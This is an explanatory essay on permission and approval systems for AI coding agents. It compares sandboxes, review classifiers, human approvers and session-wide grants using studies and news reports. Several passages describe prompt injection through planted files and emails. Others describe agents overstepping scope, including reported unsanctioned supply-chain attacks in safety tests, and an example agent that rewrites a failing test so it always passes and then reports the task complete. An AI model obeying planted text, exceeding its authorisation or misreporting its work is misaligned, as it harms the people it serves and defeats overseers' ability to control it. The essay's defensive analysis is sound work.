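
1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with no network access and records what happens.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys.
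4. A reviewer compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the reviewer approves, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. Otherwise the program restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

For the migration, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The reviewer blocked the command, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

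In Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper while keeping the same models cut the harm rate from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-code tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the other set. To check that the reviewer wasn't just blocking more, Wu and colleagues paired each hidden-code task with a harmless twin that used the same command. Their reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. A suspicious reviewer that sees only the conversation can prevent a lot of harm, but it also blocks much of the legitimate work.

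This design is attractive for the nightly Python script because the program can check what the new script did before keeping the result. It works less well for calls meant to affect something outside the sandbox. Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email, so Caper has to run the command with the network off and can show only that the command tried to connect. A hostile script might also detect the trial run and wait until later to misbehave, but neither set of tasks tested this.

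### Limits on reach

Some people would drop the reviewer and rely on the sandbox alone. A sandbox limits in advance what any script can do, so nobody has to predict how a particular script will behave. Those limits are the same on every run and don't depend on interpreting a request correctly. A planted instruction could still spoil the nightly report, but without network access the job couldn't send the client's data anywhere.

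In Codex, an operator can turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox in force. In OpenAI's snapshot, about 93% of actions never needed to leave the sandbox, which suggests that most work can be done inside it, at least for programmers. If a reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises operators to adjust the sandbox boundary first. Letting the agent write to a scratch folder, for instance, is better than relying on a reviewer that has come to approve all such requests.

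Docker's *Permissions* documents an agent program with a `restricted` mode for unattended runs. The program labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, runs the safe ones and denies the rest without asking. This is about as strict as an approval gate gets, but Docker calls it "not a security boundary" and recommends sandbox mode for real isolation, partly because the checks run in the agent program rather than the operating system. Allow rules can also undo this strictness. An operator who allows `make migrate` so that the nightly job works has approved whatever the Makefile runs for that target.

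Measurements support the sandbox view, and also show its cost. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, planted misleading text and malicious files in 23 coding tasks and ran 2,500 trials on six agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, all with the same model. They turned one protection on or off at a time:

| Setting | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on the legitimate task |
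|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping confirmations | 29.2% | 95.6% | more success |
| Cutting off the network | 57.1% | 0.8% | 24.5 percentage points less success |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 34.0 percentage points less success |

"Skipping confirmations" here means running calls without asking, which is different from having a working reviewer, such as auto mode's, check them. The starting rates differ too much between rows to compare the sizes of the falls fairly. Even so, cutting off the network nearly eliminated the attacks without anyone judging a single call.

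In some tasks, work was lost because the legitimate job and the attack needed the same capability, so removing it stopped both. An operator who wants the work done will then restore the capability and lose some of the protection. In other tasks, the agent reached a forbidden operation by a route the restriction didn't cover.

Sandboxes can also fail. Zhu and colleagues cite failures of network isolation that OpenAI and Anthropic reported during cybersecurity evaluations. Somebody has to configure the sandbox, and if the configuration is wrong, an operator who has turned off every prompt because of it has no other safeguard.

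### Accounts and routes that the task needs

Even a sandbox that works perfectly can't stop the agent from misusing access it needs. To publish Ana's tidy-up, the agent needs a network route to the team's server and an account that the server accepts. Once the sandbox provides both, the agent can push a commit that deletes the tests as well as one that renames three folders.

Opening network access only to the hosts a command needs helps a little. In Claude Code, the agent can name those hosts for a sandboxed command, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approval opens the hosts for that command only. But a code-hosting service may hold the team's private repository alongside millions of public ones, and a limit on hosts can't prevent the agent from publishing code to the wrong one. Anthropic has added a check in which the reviewer judges whether the destination of a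 push is public, private or trusted.

Sometimes an allowed call and a forbidden one have the same destination and content. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund, which is allowed while the agent's delegation is active and forbidden after somebody revokes it. The request to the payment service could be the same in both cases, so a sandbox has no basis for treating them differently. A reviewer could distinguish them, but only if the program gives it the current state of the delegation.

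Some users of auto mode keep a person involved for calls of this kind. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes when it finished at 5 a.m. The same engineer returns to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' work on his behalf. A manager at the health company Garner configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the feature, and they don't establish how safe it is. Still, the distinction these customers draw is sensible, because a proposed code change can wait until somebody reads it in the morning, but by then a colleague may already have acted on a message.

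## Whether people catch dangerous calls when asked

The manager who kept Slack messages and emails out of auto mode was counting on somebody to read each one and stop the bad ones. A session grant removes that review. How much protection is lost depends on how many harmful calls approvers stop when prompted. If they stop very few, skipping the prompt loses little, but the team needs another safeguard.

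### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic published a large test of whether people catch dangerous calls in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

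The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while they refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both the testers and the classifier caught 137 commands (937 − 800), and neither caught 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

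| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A program that ran a command only when both the classifier and the person allowed it would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 5.2% of them compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Apparently the commands that get past the classifier tend to look harmless to people too.

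Whether the person or the automated reviewer makes the final decision matters much more than whether both take part. OpenClaw's reviewer, for example, passes doubtful commands to a person, who decides whether they run. If the testers had decided on everything the classifier blocked, and had answered as they did in the study, they would have let 800 of the 937 commands run. The remaining 137 are fewer than the testers caught by themselves. An approver who knows that a reviewer has objected would presumably check more carefully, but the study didn't test that.

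### Attention over a long session

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Psychologists call this kind of decline habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points to the same effect in earlier research on security warnings. With agents, it is usually called approval fatigue. Since nearly every prompt is harmless, approving without reading rarely causes harm, and the approver gets no practice at refusing.

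The decline is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group or say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, which suggests that most testers saw the dangerous prompt fairly early. For someone supervising an agent all day, the 5% figure may be the better guide.

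Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Some may have failed to understand it, trusted the agent, or not cared what happened to a machine that wasn't theirs.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. If one call in a thousand is harmful, someone who judges every call correctly will still approve 99.9%, so the 97% doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts, though commentators often treat it as proof. The rise since March might even mean that the agent now requests fewer bad calls. The 39% rejection rate for plans, mentioned earlier, is somewhat better evidence of whether people read what they are asked to approve.

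### What the testers had at stake

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The outside vendor's involvement makes the result a little more credible. But the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't check whether they were clearly dangerous.

None of the testers' own work was at risk. Someone paid to complete a coding task has little reason to protect a disposable test environment, but might read every line when the agent is about to touch a company database. Knowing about the evaluation would tend to make testers more careful, so the net effect is hard to guess. It is also unclear how many testers could have recognised a dangerous command. The announcement's text calls them "paid professional testers", but the chart caption Willison quotes calls them "paid developers".

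The setup probably inflated the classifier's results as well. A command swapped in from outside may have nothing to do with the task, so a reviewer that compares each call with the user's request can catch it easily. A call looks much more plausible when the agent overreaches while trying to help. The classifier caught 83% of the 52 real cases of that kind described earlier.

A fairer test would also report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code's users do, about 32 of the 143 refusals would have happened whatever the prompt contained.

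Correcting for these objections could change the human figure a lot, but even quadrupling it, from 13.6% to about 54%, would not change the ranking. Sampling error isn't a serious worry either, since with this many testers the 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 16%.

The study doesn't show how well careful readers catch dangerous calls. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, auto mode is "arguably a regression". In its August announcement, the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people read requests to make such changes much more closely than the testers read theirs.

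### Harm in flagged sessions

The announcement also gives figures from real work, based on sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

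Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

These people had real projects to lose, which answers one objection to the experiment. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and people care about how the modes compare across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Then about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions contained serious harm, so auto mode had no advantage. Auto mode loses its advantage whenever the pipeline flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and the announcement doesn't give the flagging rates.

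People also choose their mode. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice uses manual approval for production systems, where an unwanted action is more likely to score a 7. So although the comparison is consistent with the experiment, it isn't a second measurement of the same thing.

### What developers report about themselves

Independent researchers have mostly asked people how they handle prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% said they did this, compared with 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

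Being careful in general made little difference. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by heavy users hearing about more problems and answering more prompts. Training that only tells approvers about the dangers therefore doesn't look very promising.

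Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, did approve actions more carefully. They less often let four of the seven types of action through unchecked, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. A diff may give them something definite to check, or careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The share who say they read carefully is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers. Those testers may have been unusually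 careless, or people may overrate their own attention.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits before a usability test. Only 3 said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they use "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompts. The sample is tiny, but if this habit is common, many standing grants reflect irritation with the current prompt rather than a decision about future calls. The gate will let later calls through either way.

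Approvers can lack information as well as attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do, so even a rested and suspicious approver would miss the danger. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how much harm prompts prevented.

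### Experiments with better results

People did considerably better than 13.6% when researchers outside Anthropic measured their behaviour. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

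Several features of the experiment made that easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, and the participants only had to supervise. More than a third of the prompts were bad, so refusing was routine, whereas a programmer may approve hundreds of commands before reaching one they should refuse. The participants had also just answered eight questions about what they would let an assistant do. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) notes that privacy questions at the start of a study can make people more cautious for the rest of it, and Yan's questions may have had a similar effect.

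Overreach is also milder than danger. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who had to approve each action allowed it. They blocked the other six about 68% of the time.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice that an agent's finished code is wrong, a task close to approval. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%.

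Participants rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks they failed. An approver's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the check worked. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. An approval that arrives two seconds after a long command appears is more worrying than one that takes a minute, although a slow approver may have been doing something else.

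In the same experiment, vigilance may have faded quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Feedback may help for longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually done, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice could also explain some or all of this improvement, since the study had no comparison group without feedback.

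A team could give its approvers feedback of this kind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the person overseeing it notices, which is essentially what Anthropic's vendor did once per tester. A team could occasionally show an approver a fake request for a dangerous call, which runs nothing if approved, and tell them immediately if they approve it. This would measure how well the team's own approvers catch dangerous calls of the kind they review, which a published average can't show.

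### Whether a rare prompt gets more attention

A program that sorts calls by their consequences, as the UT Austin lecture recommends, would rarely prompt the user. Anthropic's study put one dangerous command in a stream of ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how the same person would respond to a single message saying that the agent wants to publish to the team's server.

Approvers may do better if they are asked only about risky calls. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. The fall from 17% to 5% also suggests that fewer prompts would help. Suppose an approver catches 17% of harmful calls in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards. Over 200 prompts, that averages (50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%. If the program asked about only the riskiest 50 calls,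 the approver would stay at 17% and catch more harmful calls overall, provided those 50 included more than 8/17, or about half, of the harmful ones.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires in this way. In the simulation, asking more often improves oversight at first and then makes it worse. The paper leaves fitting this curve to real reviewers for future work.

Yan's results suggest that showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to help them catch overreach. For a second group of participants, a model let 8 harmless actions through and asked about the other 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of those cases, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. They may have assumed that the model had already screened out anything bad, or 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

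A third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted about overreaching actions, they approved 133 of 199 (67%), compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action individually. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the third group was prompted only about the kinds of action they had set to "ask". Still, setting a tool to "ask" only postpones the operator's decision, and this group usually went on to approve the action.

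None of these experiments tested an approver like Ana's maintainer, who knows the repository and gets a single request while on a train. I expect that person to do much better than 13.6%, mainly because the repository is theirs.

### A job with 200 calls

The importance of these rates depends on how often an agent attempts something harmful. Assume a job makes 200 calls, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, and that a check catches a fraction *c* of the harmful ones. The chance that at least one harmful call runs is:

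```
1 - (1 - 0.001 × (1 - c))^200

no check         c = 0        18%
person           c = 0.136    16%
classifier       c = 0.89      2%
```

At the study's rates, replacing a person's approval of every call with a broad session grant would raise the risk from 16% to 18%. To avoid that two-point increase, the person would spend about 67 minutes answering prompts, at 20 seconds each. Replacing the person with the classifier would lower the risk to 2%, but if 0.4% of harmless calls trigger the classifier, it would wrongly block something in more than half of such jobs.

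The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | No check | Person | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18% | 16% | 2% |
| 1 call in 10,000 is harmful | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 call in 100 is harmful | 87% | 82% | 20% |
| Person catches 17% for 50 prompts, then 5% | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| Person catches 59.6%, as in Yan's study | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| Classifier catches 83%, as on real overreach | 18% | 16% | 3% |

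The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented. It sets the overall level of risk but has little effect on the comparison as long as harm is rare. The human catch rate determines how much protection a grant gives up. If approvers perform as Yan's did, a grant that skips them raises the risk from 8% to 18%, and the case for asking looks fairly strong again.

The average number of harmful calls that run per job is 0.20 with no check, 0.17 with a person and 0.02 with the classifier, whether or not the calls are independent. An agent that misunderstands its task may attempt the same harmful thing ten times, and a classifier that misses it once will probably miss it again, but this concentrates the harm in fewer jobs without changing the average.

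In the calculation, a broad grant stops no harmful calls. A narrow grant would do better because it wouldn't cover every harmful call. Refusing every call that needs approval eliminates the risk from those calls, no matter how inattentive people are, so a low human catch rate doesn't weaken the case for refusal when nobody is there. It does count against holding calls for someone to review in the morning, particularly if the queue contains 40 requests.

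The formula also counts every harmful call as equally bad. If approvers miss a deleted scratch file but stop the email to 300 customers, their 13.6% understates how much harm they prevent. An average catch rate can't show whether approvers are better at catching the more harmful calls.

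## Whether an earlier approval still fits a later call

Suppose the maintainer is a better approver than anyone in those studies. The agent asks to write `tidy/plan.md`, and the maintainer reads the path and the text, finds nothing wrong, and allows file writes for the session. The maintainer has checked one call, but the agent may make 60 more under the grant. Allowing those in advance amounts to predicting that they will be as acceptable as the first. Even if each later call had only an independent 1% chance of being one the maintainer would refuse, the chance that all 60 are acceptable would be 0.99^60, or about 55%.

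Four things can change after the approval: the arguments of the call, the content the agent has read, the person speaking to it, and the agent's own aim. Under a grant that stores only the tool's name, a day in the team's chat might go like this:

| Time | File write | What has changed since the approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | the list of planned changes, to `tidy/plan.md` | nothing, since this is the call the maintainer read |
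| 11:30 | a new version of the list, over notes that Tom has added by hand | the text, and what the write destroys |
| 13:10 | a different download address in the installation guide | the agent has read a planted sentence |
| 14:00 | a change to `build.sh` | Tom is asking, not Ana |
| 15:40 | a test, rewritten so that it always passes | the agent is now trying to finish at any price |

All five calls use `file_write`, so all five run.

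### The same path with a different effect

A change in arguments is the easiest kind for a program to detect, because it can compare the new call with the old one. A grant limited to one path would stop the last three writes in the table, but not the one at 11:30, which goes to the path the maintainer approved. Writing to that path created a file at 10:05, but at 11:30 it destroys an hour of work that Tom has since done on the file.

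To catch this, the program has to check the file as well as the call, which it can do without working out what anybody meant. It could keep a fingerprint of the file after each write by the agent and prompt before the next write if somebody else has edited the file in between. It could also treat creating a file and overwriting one as separate tools, so that approval of the first doesn't cover the second.

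Quantity can matter too. Moving one file and moving 400 are different decisions, even if every single move looks reasonable.

### What the agent has read since

At 10:05 the agent had read Ana's message and a list of folder names. By 13:10 it had opened a few hundred files, including one from an outside contributor with a sentence telling agents to change the download address. Current models resist most planted instructions, as the tests described earlier showed, but the maintainer's approval adds no protection against the rest, because the maintainer couldn't take into account text the agent hadn't read yet.

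Agents also tend to ask for their first approval early in a job, when they have read the least. A session grant then applies a judgement made during the safest part of the job to the riskier part that follows.

Text that isn't meant to mislead the agent can also show that an earlier approval may not fit a later call. Suppose a maintainer has approved edits to the documentation folder for the whole session, and the agent then reads a note explaining that a nightly job publishes everything in that folder on the team's website. The maintainer might have wanted to review each edit had they known it would be published.

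One remedy is to suspend the approval as soon as the agent reads text from outside the team. Git records who committed each change, so a program could often suspend it only when the agent reads a file that outsiders have changed. But in a repository with many outside contributors, the tidy-up would lose its approval within minutes. The rule suits the nightly report better, because that job normally reads only the team's own data.

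### Phone permissions asked on first use

The closest measurements of how well a first answer predicts later ones come from phones. Android and iOS prompt the user when an app first asks for something sensitive, such as location, then apply the answer to all of that app's later requests of the same kind until the user changes a setting.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources and occasionally took a screenshot when an app made a sensitive request. Afterwards, the participants looked at their screenshots and said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%. They wanted to block 29% of requests when they could tell the app was running and 43% when they couldn't.

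Some participants judged the same kind of request from the same app twice. Their two answers matched only 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance, since two unrelated answers from people who block 35% of requests would match 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). When the app was also equally visible both times, the answers matched 83.5% of the time.

A larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), had a different result. It followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, participants answered a phone prompt about whether they would have allowed a request that had just happened, giving 4,224 answers in total. For the median participant, the first answer matched their answers to later requests 84.6% of the time.

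That median covers two groups of participants. Just over half allowed or refused nearly everything, and their first answer was right 93% of the time. The others varied their answers with the circumstances, and their first answer was right only 64% of the time.

Separating visible from invisible requests helped a lot in 2015 but made no difference in 2017 (83.3%). The later result is probably more reliable, because the 2015 comparison used far fewer repeated questions and participants had a screenshot to remind them of the circumstances. A statistical model did help. It learned from each person's earlier answers, other people's answers, and which app was on the screen. After 12 prompts, about as many as asking on first use would take, it predicted answers correctly 96.8% of the time. It helped less with people who varied their answers, cutting errors by 43% but still getting about one answer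 in five wrong.

In both studies the phone never refused anything, so people's answers had no consequences. *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, 2018) studied 37 people whose phones did refuse requests. To keep apps from crashing, the phone often gave them fake data. When it refused an app the microphone, for example, it supplied a recording of whale song. People refused 24% of requests, compared with 60% in 2017, and the first answer still failed to match about a fifth of later ones.

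| Study | First answer matched later wishes | Visibility added to the rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, 36 people | 51% | 84% | – |
| 2017, 131 people | 85% | 83% | 97% |
| 2018, 37 people | 80% | – | 90% on the phone, 95% in later analysis |

In 2018, when a user's first answer was applied to later requests, two-thirds of the resulting mistakes gave an app something that the user would have refused. Misunderstanding may be one reason. In the interviews, nearly a third of the participants didn't know that their answer would apply to later requests, and a common belief was that it lasted for a single use or for that session. A session grant is therefore closer than a permanent one to what some people think they are agreeing to, provided that the program's definition of a session matches theirs.

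### How far the phone results apply to agents

The error rates from phones don't carry over to agents. Phone users wanted to refuse between 24% and 60% of requests, while Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts. If an approver would refuse 3% of later calls regardless of what came before, an initial yes would be right 97% of the time even if it had no predictive value. For an agent, it is more useful to measure whether the grant lets through the few bad calls, because an overall match rate barely reflects this.

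Most differences between agents and phone apps make a first approval less reliable for agents. A weather app uses location for a handful of reasons, but an agent can use `file_write` for almost anything. A phone usually has one owner, while many people may speak in a team chat. Wijesekera and colleagues assumed in 2017 that no app was trying to trick their model, but anyone who plants an instruction for an agent is trying to get past its safeguards. However, a session that covers one short task leaves less time for circumstances to change than a phone setting that lasts for months.

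*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, mentioned in the last section, asked people to set permissions for an imagined future assistant that helps with tasks like travel and banking. They could choose "always" or "never", or allow or refuse once and have the assistant ask again next time. A quarter of the 20 permission questions included data that the task didn't need. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the answers of the study's 203 participants, reports that the same person would share data such as their location for one app or purpose and refuse it for another. These were hypothetical choices about sharing data, so they don't show how people judge file writes. But they suggest that people decide by purpose when the requester is an AI assistant too, and a grant that stores only a tool's name doesn't record the purpose.

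The difference in how people approve calls may be the most useful finding for a team. Someone who always approves file writes loses little by approving them once for the whole session. But for a maintainer who looks at each case, the kind a team should want, session-wide approval would be a poor substitute for their own judgement.

### Confused deputies

Suppose Tom has permission to read the repository but not to change it. At 14:00, he asks the agent to change `build.sh`. The agent can change the repository, and the maintainer has allowed file writes for the session, so the agent makes a change that Tom couldn't make himself.

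Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program in the agent's position, one that uses its own authority for someone who isn't entitled to it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler that overwrote a company's bills. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Nobody in the story had an obviously unreasonable permission. The compiler did the damage by using a permission it held for one purpose on a file that a user had chosen for another purpose.

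*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition with four conditions. Applied to Tom's request, they are:

```
1. Tom may not write build.sh
2. the agent may write build.sh
3. Tom sends the agent a request
4. because of that request, the agent writes build.sh
```

The definition doesn't mention motive, so it applies whether Tom wants to sabotage the build or has no idea that the script is off limits to him. With per-action confirmation, somebody has a chance to notice the problem between the third condition and the fourth. A session grant removes that chance for everyone whose requests it covers.

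Knowing who is speaking isn't enough to prevent this. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has logged in properly, so there is no doubt about who is asking. The agent can read the personnel database for administrative work, and it answers. It should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own. For a chat with a session grant, the corresponding rule is that a call must fall within three sets of permissions at once:

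```
allowed(c)  only if  c is in  rights(requester) ∩ rights(agent) ∩ grant
```

The maintainer's approval can then let the agent do something for Ana without asking again, but it can't give Tom rights that he lacks.

The program has to enforce such a rule, because the model probably won't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The problem therefore spreads when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case where a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without the restriction that the job was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the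 request came from an email.

When an agent follows an instruction planted in an email, the requester is whoever wrote the email, whom nobody in the conversation recognised as a participant. A planted instruction therefore often changes the requester too. If the program checked the rights of the person who wrote the text, an outsider's sentence in the repository would have no authority. Hardy's compiler received the file name in a plain command from a user, whereas an agent's choice of which text to act on can vary from run to run.

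### Whose request, and whose approval

To apply the rule, the program has to know whose request a call serves, which may be unclear in a shared chat. Suppose Ana writes "tidy up the docs folder", Tom adds "and drop the old examples while you're at it", and the agent deletes 14 files in one call. Ana started the task, Tom suggested the deletion, and the model had both messages when it produced the call.

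A cautious program would allow a call only if everyone whose message might have led to it had the right to make it. The agent then couldn't delete the examples unless Tom had the right to. But a comment from any member with few rights might also block work that Ana is entitled to request, and people would soon keep such colleagues out of the thread. Giving each person a separate session avoids this, but the team loses the shared conversation that made the chat attractive.

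*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects several people, found systems that already do part of this. They store a person's identity, authority and access together, keep users' contexts apart, and log each operation under the person whose authority it used. The review lists conflicts between several people's instructions as future work. For now, a team is probably safest limiting each grant to one named person and using the ordinary prompt or fallback whenever the program can't tell who is asking.

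The gate must also check who is answering. As ZeroClaw's empty list of approvers showed, a program may accept an approval from anyone it accepts messages from. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, OpenClaw once let a client without approval rights resolve pending approvals by chat command. Version 2026.2.2 fixed this. An approval from the wrong person does more harm as a session grant than as approval of a single call, because the grant keeps admitting calls even after people have forgotten who gave it.

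### When the agent's aim changes

By 15:40 the agent has moved a file that one of the team's tests depends on, and the test fails. Instead of undoing the move or asking Ana, the agent rewrites the test so that it always passes, then tells her the tidy-up is complete. Ana is still the person asking, and nobody has planted anything, but the agent's aim has changed from putting the repository in order to finishing the job by whatever means work.

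An improper rewrite of a test is the hardest change to catch because it can look just like a legitimate repair. A session-wide approval could exclude the tests folder, but only if the approver thought of it beforehand, and some cleanup tasks do need changes there.

Recent tests suggest that capable models do go beyond what people have authorised. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity scenarios before its public release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 carried out no such attacks in a smaller set of tests.

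In some runs, the model took unlisted actions even after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. That reasoning makes broad grants risky. Permission to use `file_write` doesn't explicitly forbid any write, so a model that thinks this way has no reason to stop at the one the maintainer had in mind.

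The 29.2% figure comes from cyberattack scenarios with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary work. A model doing routine tasks, such as tidying folders, has much less occasion to attack anyone. The institute also acknowledged that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. The difference between the models is more informative, since it suggests that a newer model can be worse at staying within its limits.

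An earlier approval may no longer fit after a change of model. The maintainer may have allowed file writes after weeks of watching one model behave well. If the operator then switches the agent to a newer model, the saved approval still applies, even though it was based on experience with the old one. The ten-field record described earlier names the agent but not the model, so it would not show this change either. If standing grants ended whenever the model changed, the team would have to answer a few more prompts.

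On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed a similar problem. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation. The finding is more credible because OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, but the news reports don't say how often the problem occurred.

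Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the new model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Users want this improvement, particularly for overnight jobs. But an agent that pushes through obstacles may also treat a limit as an obstacle, and Jain said the balance is hard to find.

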